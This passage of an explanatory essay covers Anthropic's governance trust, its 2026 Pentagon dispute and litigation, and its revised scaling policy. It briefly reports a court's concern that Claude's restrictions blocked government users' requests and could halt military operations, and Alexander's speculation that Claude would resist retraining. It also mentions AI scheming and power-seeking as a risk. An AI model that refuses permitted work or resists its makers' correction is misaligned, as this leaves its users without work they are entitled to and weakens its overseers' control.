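| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

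The founders' majority depends little on how much they own. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, and reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together own about 10 percent.

The trust's four seats out of seven are a majority, but it doesn't fully control one of them. According to ifeng, a Chinese news site summarizing a TechCrunch report, when the trust names one "designated" director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore fill three seats as it likes, the founders have three, and the employees may decide the last. Mowshowitz is presumably referring to this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to KSL, Daniela Amodei,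 Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee.

The trust also still had vacancies in October 2026. Its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive and the only one left of the original five; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them was an alignment researcher. The original trustees included one, Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

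One of the trust's four board seats was also empty that month, so the trust had filled three of the six occupied seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter that the chief executive breaks ties, which gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote if the board split evenly. The rule may have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again for the listing.

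According to the same post, nothing in the charter let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Stein-Perlman's worry about Amazon and Google is weaker now that their special shares carry no general votes. But the worry still depends on whether the agreement counts votes or shares, which outsiders can't check.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI," but that check is only indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had not found any explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI, which Alexander distrusted more,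 now has the clearer rule on this point, since its foundation's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained involved for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### One standard or two

Alexander tested OpenAI's 2023 statement almost line by line, but none of the posts in the index is mainly about Anthropic's equivalent. When Claude 3.7 replaced Claude 3.5, he relayed someone's "fantastic job, Anthropic" but did not ask whether society had adapted to Claude 3.5, a question he had raised about OpenAI's releases.

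The two companies' conduct explains much of this. By March 2025, Alexander knew of nothing at Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's exit agreements or its attempt to leave its nonprofit, so treating the two companies alike would have meant ignoring evidence.

Familiarity doesn't explain the timing of Alexander's views on Anthropic very well. He had ties to Anthropic's circle from the start, but he was harshest about the company in 2022 and warmed to it as it built up a record. He also criticized its constitution when he could have just praised its publication, and he preferred OpenAI's old legal structure to Anthropic's.

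His treatment of the trust is harder to defend. In the main part of the March 2025 essay, he called the legal duty of OpenAI's directors to humanity a "fig leaf." At the end he wrote that Anthropic "seems to be going pretty well" and that the trust "hasn't had any reason to interfere." He concluded, fairly, that nobody had seen how much power the trust had. But it had too few members and was behind on its main job, so its inaction didn't show that it had no reason to act. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had used its power at least once, to fire a chief executive.

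Alexander's familiarity with Anthropic may have made a difference here. Someone close to the company had given him a sympathetic explanation for the vacancies. He reported Stein-Perlman's criticism accurately but gave Anthropic's supporters the last word. He had wanted OpenAI to specify in advance exactly what would trigger its promises, but he did not make the equivalent request of Anthropic, which would have been to publish the percentage of shareholders needed to overrule the trust.

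## The Pentagon dispute and the case for trusting Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic unless the company dropped two conditions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. Alexander had seen little of how the company behaved when it stood to lose a lot by keeping its principles, but what he saw made him trust it more. But in the same week, Anthropic gave up a promise that many people in AI safety had considered its most important.

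### The contract and the ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

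That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put such a clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that he thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

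At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk," a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

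On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military business. He accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism.'" Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

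The negotiations had not quite ended when Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Alexander's answers to the Pentagon's defenders

Alexander took Anthropic's side in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before Hegseth had carried out the threat. He was a "sensible moderate" on autonomous weapons, which he expected to arrive eventually, and was more worried about surveillance. He also thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious AI company and would probably do much of the alignment research that happens before superintelligence, so he didn't want the government to destroy it. He had been arguing about this on Twitter all day, and much of the essay is replies to objections.

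Several of the objections were about the contract. Alexander told people who thought Anthropic had suddenly imposed conditions on the military that the conditions were in the original contract and the Pentagon was trying to change it. The court's findings support him. He agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and might reasonably not want contract clauses to restrict it, but he said that in that case it shouldn't have signed, and that it could now cancel. He objected to the Pentagon threatening to ruin a company for declining to renegotiate.

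Others said that AI was too important to national security for the usual rules to apply. Alexander thought this might be true if Anthropic had no competitors. He had heard that Claude was the only model connected to classified systems and that replacing it would be annoying, but he advised Hegseth to "just do the annoying thing." He added in a footnote that the Pentagon supposedly had Grok connected too, but wanted something better.

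He also rejected the idea that good citizens owe the military their help. He thought Anthropic had a duty to obey the law, but no further duty to violate its conscience. If Congress had passed a law compelling it to help, Anthropic should have either obeyed or refused and accepted the punishment. He therefore considered the Defense Production Act a less bad threat than the blacklist. To use it, the government would have to publicly force unwilling scientists to work on mass surveillance, and he thought the bad publicity was a check "functioning as intended."

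On whether Hegseth was just trying to get the best weapons, Alexander answered that a week earlier nobody would have considered treating an American company as a foreign adversary over a contract dispute. He expected this treatment to discourage investment, scare companies away from military contracts and give the administration a way to destroy any business it disliked.

The best objection was that a clause allowing only lawful uses already forbids illegal surveillance. Alexander did not expect this Pentagon to obey the law, and he thought secrecy would keep Anthropic from challenging an illegal program in court. But secrecy would also make a contract hard to enforce. In a footnote, he admitted he wasn't sure what would stop the Pentagon from promising not to conduct mass surveillance and then ordering it anyway. He guessed that Anthropic would refuse and that the Pentagon would have trouble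 suing over classified work. Anthropic could refuse only if it found out, though, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

More speculatively, Alexander suggested that Anthropic cared so much because it had worked hard to make Claude good, and Claude would now resist being retrained for evil purposes. He compared the Pentagon's demand to the state ordering parents to beat a well-raised son until he is willing to kill innocent people. He also questioned the wisdom of getting "killbot brains from an unwilling company which hates your guts."

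These two points support the Pentagon's case more than Alexander seems to have noticed. If Claude has its makers' moral views, and its makers distrust the people using it, a defense secretary has a good reason to keep it out of weapons systems, including those built by contractors. That would justify more than cancelling one contract, but it would not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

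He would have preferred the Pentagon to cancel its contract with Anthropic, pay any damages and switch to OpenAI or Google. The Pentagon did turn to OpenAI, but it also punished Anthropic, which supports his view that it didn't need the punishment to get a supplier.

Alexander feared that the designation could be "potentially fatal" to Anthropic, since so many companies do some business with the military. He noted forecaster Nuño Sempere's suggestion that it might cover only work on Pentagon contracts. Hegseth announced something close to the broad version Alexander feared, but his lawyers defended a narrower one, close to Sempere's. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work. Alexander was also wrong that the government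 could do this with "no legal review," because Lin blocked the measures within a month.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman said the Pentagon had assured him that it would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons either. Since Hegseth had just refused to promise this to Anthropic, many people wondered how strong the assurance was. In March Alexander published a guest post about this on Astral Codex Ten, *All Lawful Use*. Its authors were anonymous readers who did not work for the Pentagon or any major AI company. They were not lawyers, but they had consulted an expert in national security law about the parts of the contract OpenAI had released.

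They first explained what the law already allows:

1. An agency may not set out to collect data on Americans in bulk. If it taps an undersea cable to look for foreign terrorists and happens to pick up data on millions of Americans, it may keep the data, but it may search them only for particular people.
2. An agency may also buy data from a private company. It can then analyze the data in bulk, with few exceptions, of which the main one covers certain cell phone location records.
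3. In the past, cost limited what the government could do with such purchases, because nobody could read every message sent in a month. An AI could read them all and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

The government could legally use AI for what most people would call mass surveillance. The authors found nothing in the published parts of OpenAI's contract to prevent this.

The rules on autonomous weapons are even weaker. To the authors' knowledge, Congress has passed no law specifically about them, and the main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't define "appropriate." The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive at any time, so a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses may be agreeing to uses that are forbidden when it signs but allowed later.

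OpenAI answered some of this by saying that the contract referred to the laws and policies "as they exist today," including the 2023 version of the directive, so later changes would not matter. The authors replied that the first clause allowed "all lawful purposes" without mentioning a date, and that as they understood it, later clauses did not automatically override the first. Their expert thought OpenAI's reading was highly unusual. A court might still give some weight to a clause that names a dated document, so the authors have shown only that the protection is uncertain.

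OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The authors answered that an AI in a data center can steer a drone, just as a distant human pilot can. This seems right, at least where the drone has a reliable connection.

OpenAI's remaining answer was that it controlled its own safeguards and would have staff "in the loop." If the safeguards can block lawful requests that cross OpenAI's limits, they could protect people better than Anthropic's terms did, since Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms. Astral Codex Ten acknowledged this possibility but said OpenAI had revealed too little to judge. It found it strange that the company did not emphasize its most important protection or publish the clause guaranteeing it. It also asked what would prevent the Pentagon from later demanding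 that OpenAI loosen its limits, as it had demanded of Anthropic.

The post's strongest argument is the one about purchased data, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It is also a better answer to the objection about lawful uses than Alexander's earlier one, which relied on the Pentagon breaking the law. His guests showed that it might not have to.

### The Pentagon's case in court

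The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier able to withhold, change or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies and filed a brief for the government, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Unlike a software company, elected officials and their appointees are accountable for decisions about war.

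Michael gave two examples. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits, and that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The call would have allowed an exception to a ban the Pentagon had already accepted, though a commander would not want to telephone San Francisco during an emergency. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

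Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing law that Congress passed after concerns raised in 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
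| Whether Claude was a risk | No more than any other AI model that is hard to inspect | Yes, because its restrictions could interfere with military operations |

Lin found that Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. Lin noted that they had conceded Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only their distrust of Anthropic. Michael distrusted the company in large part because it had been hostile in the press, and she ruled that the government may not punish a company for its opinions. But she said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it wanted.

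The appeals court gave Hegseth's judgment much more weight. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

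The Pentagon's argument justifies buying from another company, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. It doesn't come close to justifying Trump's ban across the government or Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The government also doesn't seem to have believed that Anthropic was dangerous everywhere. The National Security Agency had begun using Claude Mythos by April, according to news reports Lin cited.

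For now, Anthropic has lost its military business but kept the rest. Lin struck down the wider measures, but the appeals court's ruling bars the Pentagon from using Claude and its contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

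### Whether the refusal proves sincerity

In his fourth footnote, Alexander connected the dispute to Anthropic's reasons for choosing which AI risks to work on. Anthropic and Amodei had recently published work suggesting that they were not fully convinced that AI would scheme against people or seek power. They planned to concentrate on what he considered smaller risks, such as people misusing AI or models having bad personalities. Alexander thought this might be their honest opinion, or it might be "an excuse to jettison annoying safety work in favor of the bottom line."

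He thought the standoff was evidence that Anthropic was honest about its views. Anthropic had said it worried about misuse, and it was now resisting misuse at the risk of its business. He inferred that its milder view of power-seeking was honest too. If so, Anthropic might "come around" when there was more evidence that AI seeks power.

The inference depends on how much the refusal cost Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions. But people also admired the company for refusing. It may have profited, according to evidence cited in the appeals court's April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in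 the App Store.

This later success doesn't weaken Alexander's argument, because what the refusal shows about Amodei's sincerity depends on what he expected at the time. Hegseth had threatened him in person two days earlier, and Amodei could not have known that a judge would step in. He may have expected some good publicity, but refusing under threat would have been a strange way to seek it.

The inference from Anthropic's conduct on misuse to its honesty about power-seeking is weaker. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's milder view is honest, and a company with an honest view would refuse Hegseth 80 percent of the time. If a company making excuses about power-seeking would refuse only 20 percent of the time, the refusal raises the chance of honesty to 80 percent. If it would refuse 60 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 57 percent.

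These numbers are invented, but the higher figure for the excuse-maker is plausible. A company can care deeply about surveillance and still fool itself about power-seeking, because the two concerns require different sacrifices. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep training larger models. If it concluded that its models were likely to seek power, it might have to stop training them, which would threaten the whole business. Giving in to the Pentagon could also have hurt the company, because employees might have quit over autonomous weapons.

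Alexander is therefore right that the refusal counts against the most cynical view of Anthropic, that its principles are only marketing. The refusal is weaker evidence on whether the company is honest with itself about power-seeking, and no evidence on whether its view is correct. Buck Shlegeris, for one, denies that it is. There was also some news that week on the separate question of whether Anthropic would act on new evidence.

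### The third Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for which safeguards its models need at each level of ability. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. GovAI adds that such policies have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

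The new version dropped that promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company's reason was that following such a rule blindly would not make the world safer when competitors were also building AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a process for outside review. An appendix lists commitments relating to competitors.

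Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the changes, defended them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments." But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers setting goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

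Some critics said Anthropic's own employees had given them that impression. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, staff had contrasted the policy with any vague promises about not advancing AI capabilities, calling it an explicit commitment and saying he should hold Anthropic to it. He thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent, but someone else disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

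Eliezer Yudkowsky was less surprised. Mowshowitz quotes him saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and asking people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit but wanted to see where he had said so in advance.

Karnofsky has a good case about the wording, since Anthropic had left itself a way out. Alexander could hardly dismiss his case on strategy, having argued in 2022 that slowing the careful companies would give careless ones the lead. Anthropic also announced the change, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it.

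But people had wanted the promise because companies were racing, and if it applied only when competitors made the same one, it was never much use in a race. Before Anthropic changed it, its policy was probably the closest any company had come to the kind of fixed, advance commitment Alexander had wanted from OpenAI. The new version relies more on risk reports, like the February one that METR criticized.

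This weakens Alexander's hopeful suggestion at the end of his footnote that Anthropic would take power-seeking more seriously once there was better evidence. Under the old policy, Anthropic had at least promised to stop if its safeguards weren't good enough. Under the new one, it might sincerely accept the evidence and warn everyone but keep building because its competitors hadn't stopped, which would leave the danger much the same.

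Alexander's essay on the Pentagon came out the same week but doesn't discuss the new policy. He complained that AI companies "haven't been great at choosing principles over profits lately," but didn't name any. By July Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix on competitors.

### Trust in Anthropic after February

In his essay on the Pentagon, Alexander called Amodei "a precious resource that must be defended." He sounded less warm in April, when he told Rob Bensinger that Amodei was only partly an ally, but he was arguing about strategy then, whereas the essay had defended Amodei against a government trying to ruin him. In July, Alexander endorsed an agreement with China that would make it much less important whether the head of any one company could be trusted.

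In October, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic "a frustrating company" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to take bold stands and at other times deeply disappoints him. His recent complaints included a leaked draft bill on AI regulation, which he thought wasn't clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. He wrote that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

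Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was harsher in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He did not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he thought Anthropic's leaders were failing in that duty. In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper had asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high."

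Amodei may have been giving his honest opinion, as Alexander's footnote suggests. But he had earlier put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Viewers who heard only the September answer would have had little idea that he considered the risk nearly that large.

The LessWrong user CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, also listed points in the company's favor: its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. CA23 nevertheless considered Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed. Judging by the company's behavior, CA23 thought it meant to race to the most capable AI it could control and then spend its lead on alignment research before going further. This is close to the race argument Alexander reconstructed in 2023 and has the same weakness,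 since CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.
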